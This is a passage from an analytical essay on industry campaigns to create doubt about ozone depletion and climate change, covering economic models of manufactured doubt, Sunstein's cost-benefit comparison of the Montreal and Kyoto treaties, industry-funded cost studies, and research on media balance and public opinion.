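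If scientists already put the probability of harm at 0.6 or more, the agency funds far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, to bring them so close to the truth that the industry has no room to campaign. Bramoullé and Orset call this "scientific overkill." If scientists start at 0.5 or below, the agency funds almost nothing, because they calculate that a little research would leave people worse off than none. With a starting belief of 0.9, the populist government alone achieves about 10 percent of the welfare that ideal policy would produce, and the agency raises this to about 53 percent. The agency cannot raise it further because the rules still follow public opinion.

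In the 1980s, federal agencies did ozone research that resembled scientific overkill, such as NASA's flights into the Antarctic ozone hole, even though the administration disliked new regulation. Either the agencies had a good deal of independence in practice, or officials cared about more than keeping the public calm.

### Misleading people with honest studies

An industry can create doubt without buying reports that always find no harm. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated a campaign in which every study is honest and the industry pays for none of them. They asked whether the tobacco companies' methods alone could have delayed regulation, since smoking was so common that laws might have changed slowly anyway.

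In their simulation, scientists choose between a familiar option that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds slightly more often, say 55 percent. Those who favor the new option test it, share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research but listen to some of the scientists. They start out skeptical, and on average they put the chance that the new option is better at 25 percent. A propagandist reads all the results and forwards to policymakers only the ones where the new option happened to do badly.

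Small studies produce many misleading results. If the new option works 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-trial studies will record success in fewer than half of their trials. That share falls to about 13 percent with 100 trials per study and to less than a tenth of 1 percent with 1,000.

In simulations with 20 scientists doing ten trials each, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while policymakers became convinced of the opposite. Policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more of the scientists or when the difference between the options was larger. Adding scientists often made policymakers easier to mislead, because they still heard from the same number while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. A long debate helped whichever side was already persuading policymakers, so slow progress toward a consensus could benefit the propagandist.

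Weatherall and colleagues also gave the propagandist money for its own experiments, which it ran honestly but published only when the results suited it. Its best approach was to make each study as small as possible. With 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so in which the trial failed. If it ran a single study of 1,000 trials, it would almost certainly have nothing to publish. Even so, forwarding other people's results was often the better tactic, because it cost less and nobody could dismiss the studies as industry work.

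Companies have also backed sound research on a different question. The cigarette makers' research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the companies by drawing attention to a cause other than smoking. ExxonMobil's use of Lloyd Keigwin's Sargasso Sea temperatures is closer to the simulation, because the company took genuine data from a scientist it had not hired and left out the rest of the record.

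A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who passed on one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved toward the truth, because the results supporting it were stronger on average, but often much more slowly than when the reporter passed on two random results or all of them. Balanced reporting never improved their beliefs. The economist Jesse Shapiro has offered a reason reporters do it anyway. In his model, which Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020) summarize in their own *Merchants of doubt*, a journalist repeats special interests' claims, knowing they are false, to avoid looking biased.

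The simulated policymakers are gullible in two ways. They count a study twice when both a scientist and the propagandist report it, and they don't take into account that the propagandist's studies all point the same way. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. They suggest that officials might adjust for evidence that someone has filtered, but warn that some sensible-looking ways of doing this can leave people permanently divided. Their more practical advice is to listen to as many scientists as possible and to fund a few large studies instead of many small ones. The Ozone Trends Panel and the IPCC gave governments this broader view of the science by reviewing the evidence as a whole, which makes it harder to mislead officials with a selection of it.

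### Discrediting the messenger

Governments often rely on environmental groups and scientists to tell them how serious a problem is, so an industry can attack those sources instead of the evidence. In a paper that shares its title with Oreskes and Conway's book, the economists Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon show how this can work even on a policymaker who knows exactly what the industry is doing.

In their model, an environmental group knows whether a problem is serious. A moderate group speaks up only when it is, while a radical group always speaks up. The policymaker cannot tell which kind of group it is facing, and making any policy has a fixed cost, such as the staff time, hearings and legal steps a new regulation requires.

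In their example, the policymaker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the group is radical. A company pays for an investigation and promises to publish the result. The investigation always finds a radical group to be radical, but it also reaches that verdict on a moderate group half the time, so the verdict is "radical" 55 percent of the time. Because the policymaker knows that the company has rigged the investigation, a verdict of "radical" raises their estimate only to 18 percent, while a verdict of "moderate" lowers it to zero. On average, the policymaker's estimate stays at 10 percent.

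The company can still gain from this. Suppose the policymaker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the problem is serious and will make policy only if that estimate rises to 60 percent. If the policymaker's suspicion of the group is 10 percent, hearing from the group raises the estimate to 71 percent, and the policymaker acts. If the suspicion is 18 percent, the estimate reaches only 58 percent, and the policymaker does not act. The investigation reduces the share of serious problems that the policymaker acts on from 100 percent to 45 percent. The company takes a risk, because a group that the investigation clears becomes fully credible, and the rule that follows will be as strict as possible.

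This result depends on the fixed cost of making policy. Without that cost, the policymaker would always do something, and extra suspicion would gain the company nothing on average. Arguments that regulation is burdensome therefore help attacks on credibility work, even though the two concern different things. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon also find that the policymaker benefits by saving the cost of some policies, though they don't claim that society does.

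The weak point is the promise to publish. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon use Frederick Seitz's 1996 article accusing Ben Santer of corrupting peer review as an example of such attacks, but the article was not an investigation that might have cleared Santer. A careful reader who expected Seitz to attack regardless would have learned nothing from it. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report anyway, so the attack probably worked better on newspaper readers than on the officials who had seen the review process.

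Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon suggest a think tank as a more believable substitute for the rigged investigation, because a company cannot quickly change who works there. The company does best with a think tank that may or may not be radical. In the example above, the ideal one would look 60 percent likely to be radical. When it and the environmental group contradict each other, the policymaker cannot be sure enough to act. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon point to the American Enterprise Institute, where one fellow had written in favor of carbon taxes and another described climate activists as followers of a "secular religion." But a mixed staff is weak evidence of this strategy, because an institute may simply tolerate disagreement. According to the published version, a think tank also cannot always do as well as the rigged investigation.

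A later paper, *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024), models the payment to such an intermediary. The intermediary runs an experiment for its sponsor, and the person it wants to influence can choose one of two risky actions or a safe option, such as delay.

### Does the model explain DuPont?

DuPont's quick reversal in March 1988 is what Bramoullé and Orset's model would predict. Some companies that used CFCs also moved quickly. In April, makers of plastic foam food containers said they would stop using the chemicals, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

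The model also fits the quiet period before that. When forecasts of ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, scientists became less worried, and the industry needed less effort to keep the public calm. Public campaigning against CFC rules did decline in those years.

The model fits less well after 1985. In the model, the industry spends more as scientists become more worried, until it quits. DuPont instead began to accept limits in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. By then it also expected to profit from substitutes, a factor that Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize and the model leaves out.

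If selling substitutes let the industry in the example recover half of the profit that regulation takes away, the effect on its decision would be the same as doubling the price of a report from 5 to 10. No campaign in the example pays, at any level of scientific belief, once a report costs more than about 8, so the industry would stop at once even if scientists had learned nothing new. The sudden reversal therefore supports the idea that companies weigh the cost of creating doubt against its return, but we can't tell from it how much was due to stronger evidence and how much to a new product.

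### Why climate doubt outlasted the consensus

Climate seems to contradict the model, because the campaign did not collapse once scientists had reached a consensus. Climate Home's *Climate denial is alive and kicking say scientists* reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the University of Exeter counted 203 documents from skeptical organizations in 1990–97 and 16,028 in 1998–2013, a rise from about 25 a year to about 1,000. The growth of the web must account for some of the rise, since it made publishing cheap and old pages easy to find, but output plainly didn't stop.

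The cost of producing doubt may explain the difference. If a report in the example cost 1 unit instead of 5, the industry would hold citizens' belief at about 0.1. It would not give up until scientists thought there was less than one chance in a billion that the activity was harmless, so in practice it would never give up. The Global Climate Coalition's budget was tiny compared with what binding limits might have cost its members, so doubt was very cheap for them. They also had no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes that could have made those limits profitable.

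This fix also weakens the model, because the model can now fit either outcome. It implies that an industry stops suddenly if reports are expensive and never stops if they are cheap. To test the model, researchers would need to estimate each industry's spending and potential losses before looking at how its campaign ended.

Bramoullé and Orset also assume that the industry acts as a unit and seeks only profit. Companies left the climate coalition one at a time over several years, each with its own customers and shareholders to consider. Many of the people who kept writing worked at think tanks and opposed regulation on principle, so they would have had no reason to stop when the campaign was no longer profitable.

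In the model, the government also knows the cost of regulation, C, so the industry gains nothing by disputing it. In reality, an industry can gain by disputing the cost, and its incentive to do so grows as scientists become more certain. At a belief of 0.97, one more report lowers the public's estimate by two percentage points, whereas a high cost estimate can defeat a rule however sure everyone is of the harm. The coalition's turn toward economic arguments in 1995 is consistent with this reasoning.

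The Dublin and Exeter researchers found that the skeptical organizations as a group moved in the opposite direction, from questioning whether climate policies were useful toward disputing the science. Casting doubt on the consensus weakened support for every climate policy at once, so the organizations didn't have to fight each one separately. Companies that dealt directly with Congress had a specific treaty to defeat, which may explain why they chose differently.

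The model also leaves out direct lobbying, because its government simply follows public opinion and companies have no reason to lobby it. Bramoullé and Orset suspect that if they added lobbying, it would rise suddenly when a communication campaign suddenly ended. The Global Climate Coalition did step up its work in the Senate before Kyoto, but it kept questioning the science at the same time, rather than replacing one tactic with the other as they would expect.

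## Could doubt have changed what the United States expected to gain from each treaty?

In the economists' models, doubt can lower the harm a government expects to avoid. Whether doubt could have reversed the American decisions on ozone and climate depends on how large that harm looked relative to the cost of acting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the estimates for both treaties in his 2007 article *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

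Both treaties dealt with long-lived gases from many countries, and both asked more of rich countries than of poor ones. Yet the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988, under a Republican president not known for environmental protection, while no senator publicly supported ratifying Kyoto under a Democratic one. Sunstein's explanation is that Americans expected to gain far more than they paid under Montreal and far less under Kyoto. The explanation depends on perceived gains and costs, so Sunstein doesn't vouch for any particular number and argues only that officials and senators had a rough sense of the sizes involved.

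### Montreal paid at almost any probability

The table gives the EPA's estimates of what Americans would gain and pay, in billions of 1985 dollars. The last row is the cost divided by the benefit, which is the probability of harm, p, at which p × H equals C.

| | Montreal Protocol | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |
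| Break-even probability | 0.6% | 1.5% |

On these figures, the treaty was worth joining if officials thought there was more than about a 1 in 170 chance that CFCs would do the damage the EPA projected. An official who was 95 percent sure that the ozone theory was wrong would still have expected $179 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Exaggerating the cost would have changed this conclusion only if officials believed that limits cost 170 times the EPA's estimate.

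The benefits to the United States of cutting alone would also have exceeded the costs, though this would mostly have delayed the ozone loss. Without any controls, the world was projected to lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 and 50 percent by 2100. If only the United States cut, the loss would be 10.4 percent in 2050 but still 49 percent in 2100, because other countries' production would keep growing. With the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2 percent.

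The size of the benefits is easy to attack. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC production fell by half. The first figure averages roughly 28,000 deaths a year over nearly 180 years, while the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely* put the actual toll in 1991 at about 8,500 a year. The projection is so high because it assumes that governments would do nothing for a century while half the ozone disappeared.

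The dollar value also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists shrink future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. A $1,000 benefit a century from now is worth about $138 today at 2 percent a year, but less than $8 at 5 percent. The EPA used a relatively low rate, and most of the deaths it counted were decades away. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, attacked the agency's estimates for later ozone rules in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*. The paper calls the benefits grossly overstated and objects that nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light.

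Montreal's expected benefits exceeded its costs by enough to allow for errors of this kind. If the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the treaty would still have broken even at a probability of about 6 percent. If it had overstated them a hundredfold, the break-even probability would have been 59 percent, and only then would an ordinary level of doubt have mattered.

The EPA's estimates also came late. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the source of the table, is dated August 1, 1988, almost a year after governments signed the treaty. But officials had similar numbers before the signing. In May 1987, Thomas Moore used *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), a memo from the President's Council of Economic Advisers, to ask for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the briefing for the administration's internal debate. Drawing on the EPA's risk assessment, he wrote that a freeze and a 20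 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. A further 30 percent cut would prevent 78,700 more.

These add up to just under 1.1 million deaths, less than a quarter of the number in the EPA's later analysis. If the dollar benefits shrank in proportion, the break-even probability would rise only to about 2.6 percent. Moore's breakdown also suggests that doubt could more easily have weakened the case for deeper cuts. The freeze and the first cut accounted for 93 percent of the lives saved, so officials who resisted deeper cuts had a better argument than those who opposed any limit.

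Historians disagree about whether such sums influenced the decision. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, concludes that economic arguments played a significant role. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, replies to Sunstein that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. In this account, a coalition of officials and scientists at the EPA, NASA and the State Department overcame White House resistance, helped by chance circumstances such as American manufacturers' wish for European rivals to face the same rules.

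Grundmann relies mainly on the memoir of the negotiator Richard Benedick, but Sunstein quotes the same memoir to support the opposite view. Benedick called the Council's study "a major break" in the dispute within the administration. He wrote that it found the value of preventing deaths far greater than the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimates. Most likely, the coalition pushed for the treaty and the study weakened its opponents' case. The Senate had also voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask Reagan for strong action, and few senators would have needed a cost-benefit study to do so.

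Doubt was much more likely to make a difference in the early 1980s, when falling forecasts of ozone loss and the assumption of flat CFC sales made the estimated harm look small. No one had yet valued that harm in the trillions of dollars. Once officials accepted that production would keep growing, the estimate became so large that doubts about the chemistry could no longer change the decision.

### Kyoto lost money even if the science was certain

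Sunstein's Kyoto table uses projections from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are in billions of 1990 dollars and again cover only the United States.

| | Kyoto Protocol | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | −313 | −325 |
| Break-even probability | none | none |

Even if scientists were completely certain about global warming, Americans would still spend $325 billion under the Kyoto Protocol to avoid $12 billion of harm. The benefits would have to be 27 times as large for Americans to break even. Sunstein put the benefit of acting alone at zero because he assumed that American cuts would not noticeably reduce the damage at home.

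The benefit was low mainly because the treaty would hardly have changed the temperature. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100. Developing countries had no limits, industrialized countries had promised only to return to slightly below their 1990 levels, and past emissions would go on warming the planet. Nordhaus and Boyer also expected warming to hurt Americans less than most people. In a shorter version of the article, published in 2008, Sunstein reproduces their estimates that 2.5°C of warming would reduce annual output by 0.45 percent in the United States, 2.83 percent in Western Europe and 4.93 percent in India.

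The cost depends mostly on emissions trading, which lets a country that finds cuts expensive pay another country to make them. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the American cost at $852 billion with no effective trading, $325 billion with trading among industrialized countries and $91 billion with trading worldwide. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the benefit.

Someone who accepted these projections therefore did not need scientific doubt to oppose the treaty. Persuading every skeptic in the Senate that warming was real would not have changed the projected costs and benefits, which is consistent with the wording of the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

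Kyoto's low expected benefit also helps explain why senators objected so strongly to its exemption for developing countries. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to cut CFCs, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Montreal did set later limits for these countries, while Kyoto set none. But senators also had more reason to accept an exemption in 1988, when the Montreal treaty was expected to bring Americans benefits worth 170 times what it cost them.

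Scientific doubt could still affect the Kyoto estimates, because H also depends on science. A prediction that the planet would warm modestly, with modest effects, is a position on climate science. Mobil's advertisements had questioned how much the planet would warm as well as whether it would. Doubt about the severity of warming kept expected benefits low even among people who accepted that it was happening.

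According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, fossil fuel producers welcomed Nordhaus's optimistic estimates of climate damage but opposed the global carbon tax he proposed. His proposal makes it hard to dismiss the table as industry work. The omissions from his estimates are a more serious concern.

### What the Kyoto estimates left out

Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Terry Dinan, its adviser on climate policy, criticized the table in their 2008 *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. They argue that it poorly reflects the main reason for limiting emissions, which is the chance of a catastrophe such as rapid sea level rise or a large release of methane from thawing ground. Nordhaus and Boyer did include catastrophe, but as a single probability that the world would lose a quarter of its income, and they then divided the expected loss among countries. Orszag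 and Dinan object that this converts an uncertain but enormous loss into a small and certain one.

They suggest treating emission cuts as insurance. People buy fire insurance even though they will probably pay more in premiums than they ever collect, because a fire would ruin them. On this view, uncertainty about the climate is a reason to act, since the outcome could be better than the best estimate but could also be much worse.

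Suppose a climate catastrophe would cost Americans $20 trillion, about two years of national output at the time. By a rough calculation, Kyoto would have had to reduce the chance of that catastrophe by about 1.6 percentage points to cover its net cost of $313 billion. That is a small change in a probability nobody knew well, but a treaty that lowered temperatures by only 0.03°C might not have achieved it. The insurance argument is clearer for a much stronger agreement than for Kyoto alone.

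In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw objects to Sunstein's comparison of the treaties partly because Kyoto might have led to a stronger agreement. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich ones showed that they would cut first. If American cuts had brought China and India into a later treaty, part of that treaty's benefit should be credited to Kyoto. Sunstein acknowledges this possibility but leaves it out of his table because no one could say how likely it was.

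Magraw also argues that no one can meaningfully price damage to cultures, ecosystems or human rights, and that the choice of discount rate largely decides the answer for harm that falls on later generations. Magraw concludes that cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto were so speculative as to be meaningless. Magraw goes too far in saying that the method cannot account for side effects that have no market price, since the EPA put a dollar value on skin cancer deaths in its ozone analysis. The problem with climate is that the answer changes so much with the assumptions. The estimates Sunstein lists for the total damage from warming run from around 1 percent of a rich country's output to 20 percent of the world's.

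The estimate for Montreal therefore deserves more confidence than the one for Kyoto. Montreal would still be worth its cost even if its benefits had been greatly overstated. Kyoto's costs exceed its benefits on Nordhaus and Boyer's numbers, but a lower discount rate, worldwide emissions trading and a larger allowance for catastrophe could together reverse that result.

Magraw, who worked in the government from 1992 to 2001, says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American climate policy. Magraw attributes the policy to other factors, including a Congress hostile to regulation and the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of international law. At a White House ceremony in 2001, one of Magraw's staff asked President Bush why he would not sign Kyoto. According to several witnesses, Bush said that it "wouldn't be cool."

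That is good evidence that officials did not consult a table, and Sunstein does not claim they did. The dates also support this, since Nordhaus and Boyer's book came out three years after the Senate's resolution. But senators said in 1997 that a treaty might seriously harm the economy, and their impression of the cost may have come from estimates the oil industry had been paying for since 1991.

### How the industry raised the expected cost

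The historian Benjamin Franta, in *Weaponizing economics* (2021), traces these estimates to a small group of economists at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, whom the American Petroleum Institute hired repeatedly. Franta interviewed one of them, Paul Bernstein, in 2017. He discloses that he has advised on climate lawsuits.

David Montgomery wrote the first report in 1991. He concluded that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent would require a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national output by 1.7 percent by 2020. He also wrote that avoiding warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100, and never more than 0.5 percent of output after that. The report acknowledged that the institute had paid for it, but when William O'Keefe of the institute cited it in a letter to the *New York Times* the next year, he described the firm only as an economics research organization.

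In a 1993 study that the institute commissioned through a different consulting firm, Montgomery estimated that President Clinton's proposed energy tax would eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs. When someone at a press conference asked whether the work was an independent survey that would stand up to peer review or something commissioned to meet a client's expectations, Montgomery replied, "It was certainly the first."

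The study that mattered most for Kyoto appeared in 1997. Montgomery, Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford built their estimate in several steps:

- They projected that without a treaty, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60 percent by 2030.
- They compared this with a path on which emissions returned to 1990 levels by 2010, and another on which they fell 10 percent lower. The gap was the amount to cut each year.
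- They assumed that people would make most of these cuts by using less energy, and calculated how high the price of energy would have to rise to make them do so.
- They converted that price into lost output, lost jobs and lower trade.

The result was a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030.

Two assumptions pushed the estimate up. The economists assumed that the economy was already performing at its best, so any limit on emissions had to make it worse. They also assumed that energy without emissions would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if it turned out cheaper than expected. The ozone treaty had just given reason to doubt such cost assumptions, because substitutes for CFCs arrived sooner and cost less than forecast. But economists often make the first assumption, and in 1997 nobody could be sure that clean energy would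 become cheap.

The larger problem was that the models left out the benefits. "The models we had did not look at the benefit side," Bernstein told Franta. He thought the petroleum institute knew the models would show a cost, and that this suited its purpose. He did not say that the economists left out the benefits intentionally, though Brulle cites the interview as an admission that they did. Bernstein described a limit of the models, stood by the cost estimates as sound economics, and regretted that he had not been in a position to tell "the whole story." He objected to people using the reports to argue for doing nothing.

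A study of costs alone is normal economics and can help a government choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, but it cannot show whether the goal is worth reaching. The industry's economists estimated C, the cost term in the inequality, and the companies presented it as if it settled the question. By the three marks of a doubt campaign, the work was organized, paid for and used to delay regulation, and its sponsors often hid their funding. But it disputed the expected cost of a rule, not the evidence of harm, so it fits the definition only where companies combined it with doubt about the science.

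In July 1997 Senator Chuck Hagel cited Charles River Associates in support of his resolution, calling it "a leading economic modeling firm" without mentioning its ties to the oil industry. He also put two articles into the Congressional Record, one by Fred Singer and another in which a former congressman cited the firm's cost estimates.

Hagel also overstated the estimated loss. He said that holding emissions at 1990 levels would "reduce economic growth by one percent a year." According to a Mobil advertisement, the study estimated that national output would be $105 billion lower in 2010, or roughly 1 percent of the economy that year. Losing a percentage point of growth every year would leave the economy about 10 percent smaller after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

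Mobil's advertisement also helps to explain the 50-cent rise in gasoline prices that other industry advertisements warned about that autumn. Mobil converted the study's carbon prices into a range of 50 cents to $1.50 a gallon, and the other advertisements used the low end. The figure was not absurd, since a later Department of Energy study projected 2010 gasoline prices from $1.39 to $1.91 a gallon, a range of 52 cents.

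Industry and White House estimates of the treaty's cost were furthest apart in 1998. The Clinton administration estimated $7 billion to $12 billion, while an article citing a study sponsored by the Global Climate Coalition gave a figure of up to $120 billion. The coalition also circulated a study by Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates, paid for by the petroleum institute, that estimated the cost at $2,700 a year for a family of four. The administration expected the average family's energy bill to rise by $70 to $110, a narrower measure that leaves out lost income.

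Sunstein calls the Wharton firm's figures wildly inflated but notes that they were widely publicized. A tenfold disagreement alone does not show bad faith, because Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate varied ninefold depending on how much emissions trading they assumed. Both sides had a reason to choose assumptions that favored their case. The Energy Department's figures were well above the White House's, which suggests that the administration's estimate was too low.

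By Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, Kyoto was a bad bargain for Americans at $91 billion, so the industry didn't need to exaggerate. Its studies mattered more as an answer to the White House's claim that the treaty would be cheap. If senators had believed that claim, moral arguments or the hope of a stronger agreement might have persuaded some of them to support the treaty.

Politicians went on citing the firm long after Kyoto. Senator James Inhofe used its estimates against bills to cap emissions in 2004, 2005 and 2008, and told the Senate in 2013 that to his knowledge no one had challenged the firm's credibility. In 2017 President Trump justified leaving the Paris climate agreement with a forecast of 6.5 million lost jobs. The forecast came from a study paid for by a business lobbying group and written by Montgomery, Bernstein and others, who by then worked for another consulting firm.

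### Why Britain and France wanted to wait on ozone

Britain and France had access to the same ozone science as the United States, but together with Italy they led the European Community in urging governments to "wait and learn." European officials accused the Americans of scare-mongering and said the 1978 ban on CFC spray cans had been a hasty response to panic.

European governments faced higher costs than the United States did. The United States had already given up CFC spray cans, so its 1983 proposal that other countries do the same cost Americans almost nothing. Britain would have lost part of a profitable industry. CFC exports were an important source of foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to ICI, one of the world's largest producers. Industry groups warned European governments that tens of thousands of jobs were at risk, and the European public paid far less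 attention to the ozone layer than Americans did.

Higher costs alone cannot justify the delay. Suppose Britain stood to gain about $357 billion from the treaty, a tenth of the American gain, and had to pay $21 billion, the same as the whole American economy. The treaty would still have been worth the cost if ministers saw a 6 percent chance that the EPA's projections were right. They had good reasons to call the evidence uncertain before 1987, but it was hardly that weak.

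Sunstein suggests that European governments may not have known how much they stood to gain. Or they may have given ICI's losses more weight than skin cancers that would appear decades later among people who did not know they were at risk. Either way, uncertainty was a convenient reason to give in public. Grundmann writes that Britain cited uncertainty until other members of the Community outmaneuvered it, and accepted strict limits only after Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher took up environmental causes. By then ICI had also seen that it could make money from substitutes.

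On climate change the two sides reversed positions, and Europe pressed for binding limits while the United States asked for delay. Sunstein argues that costs explain this too. Germany's emissions had already fallen about 10 percent by 1997 because industry in the former East Germany had collapsed, and Britain's were 5 percent below their 1990 level. Russia's were down 30 percent, and under its Kyoto target it could sell the difference to other countries.

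Sunstein somewhat overstates how easily Germany and Britain could meet their Kyoto targets. He compares their progress with the European Union's overall target of 8 percent, but his own table lists national targets of 21 percent for Germany and 12.5 percent for Britain, so in 1997 each was less than halfway to its target. European governments may also have cared more about the damage from warming, since Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to cost Western Europe six times as much as the United States, as a share of output.

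## How much did the campaigns change public opinion and policy?

If Nordhaus and Boyer's projections are right, a senator could accept everything scientists said about global warming and still have good reason to vote against Kyoto. The treaty's failure is therefore poor evidence that the doubt campaign worked. Companies clearly ran campaigns, but that doesn't show that the campaigns changed people's beliefs or that those changes affected government policy.

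Internal memos, budgets and minutes from the companies and their coalitions prove that the campaigns existed. Their size is less certain. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of an international assessment, cites an analysis that estimated the combined yearly income of 91 organizations opposed to climate action at just over $900 million in the early 2000s. Many of these organizations also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so they spent less than that on climate.

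There is good experimental evidence that such campaigns can change beliefs, but the evidence from outside experiments is patchy. The evidence that they changed policy is weaker, and the best of it concerns lobbying rather than doubt campaigns.

### Experiments on apparent disagreement

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment in which randomly chosen groups read versions of the same text that differed in how confident scientists appeared to be about an environmental problem. Any difference in the groups' answers therefore came from the wording. Even modest dissent lowered support for policy, and the effect did not depend on respondents' socioeconomic characteristics.

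In Bramoullé and Orset's model, by contrast, one contrary report barely changes the beliefs of citizens who are nearly certain of a harm, because they weigh it against all the earlier scientific findings. Most people don't know those findings, and a report of disagreement may be much of what they know about a subject. If so, a small campaign can be worth running even when scientists are nearly certain, which would help explain why climate doubt lasted so long.

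Researchers have also tested the effect of the petition against Kyoto that Frederick Seitz promoted in 1998. They asked about 2,000 Americans online what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who read only that 97 percent agree raised their estimates by about 20 points, while people who saw only the petition lowered theirs by about 9. Those who read the 97 percent figure and then saw the petition ended with roughly the same estimates they started with. But the order can matter. Stecuła and colleagues describe an experiment in which the accurate message still worked when it came after the misleading one.

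The petition experiment also tested warnings given in advance, which psychologists call "inoculation". A general warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided preserved about a third of the 20-point gain. A detailed warning, which explained that some of the petition's signatures were fake and few signers had any training in climate science, preserved about two-thirds.

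Cook (2019) argues in *Understanding and countering misinformation about climate change* that efforts to reduce polarization rarely address the misinformation behind it. Cook and colleagues found in experiments that explaining a misleading technique beforehand could neutralize its effect.

Many of these studies are based on the assumption that perceived agreement among experts is a "gateway" to people's other beliefs about climate change. In most tests, researchers have raised perceived agreement and looked for changes in the other beliefs. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a newer test of the reverse process, in which misinformation lowers perceived agreement, and reports evidence for it.

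These experiments show that messages casting doubt can work, but they don't measure how much the actual campaigns achieved. Participants usually read one message and answer questions minutes later. Outside an experiment, people can ignore an advertisement, forget it or hear the other side the next day. They may also see similar messages for twenty years, which no experiment has reproduced.

The experiments also mostly concern doubt about the science, but the campaigns disputed costs and fairness as well. Stecuła and colleagues report that contrarian arguments shifted from attacking the science to attacking the solutions between 2000 and 2020. The Dublin and Exeter researchers found the opposite trend among skeptical organizations up to 2013, so the trend may depend on which texts researchers collect.

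### Contrarians in the news

Newspapers were one way for a campaign to reach the people it wanted to persuade. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) took a random sample of 636 news stories on global warming from four leading American newspapers: the *Wall Street Journal*, *Los Angeles Times*, *New York Times* and *Washington Post*. Of these stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff classed a story as balanced if it gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming.

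*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise for later years with 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries. Two people independently coded each of 4,856 articles, of which 2,662 discussed the causes of climate change. The table compares the results as percentages of the relevant articles in each study.

| How the article treated the human role | 1988–2002 | 2005–2019 |
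|---|---|---|
| Presented only the human role | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Emphasized the human role, with other causes or views | 35.3 | 90.0 |
| Gave roughly equal weight to both sides | 52.6 | 5.6 |
| Emphasized doubt about the human role | 6.2 | 4.2 |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared the coverage with the IPCC's position and found a significant gap in every year from 1990. But the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until late 1995, so a reporter who gave both views equal space in 1992, when the statistical test showed its strongest result, was not obviously misleading anyone. Supran and Oreskes allowed for this when they judged Exxon's early documents. The criticism of balanced reporting is much stronger from 1996 on, when the gap was still significant every year.

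The improvement after 2005 is probably real but hard to measure precisely, because the later sample leaves out the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times* and includes letters and editorials, which the earlier one excluded. Some conservative newspapers, such as Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, were significantly less accurate than the others.

McAllister and colleagues note that researchers often cite the 2004 article as evidence of a continuing problem. For example, Aronczyk (2025) writes in *Steering the Climate Discourse* that balance has widened the gap between scientific and public understanding since at least 2004. The later figures make this claim doubtful for most major newspapers.

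Opponents of climate action could still get more attention than their numbers justified. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wetts, which found that three national American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those calling for it.

For *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (2019), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling searched about 100,000 articles for mentions of 386 prominent contrarians and the 386 most-cited climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles overall, but in less than 1 percent more across 30 mainstream outlets. Most of the difference came from blogs and smaller websites.

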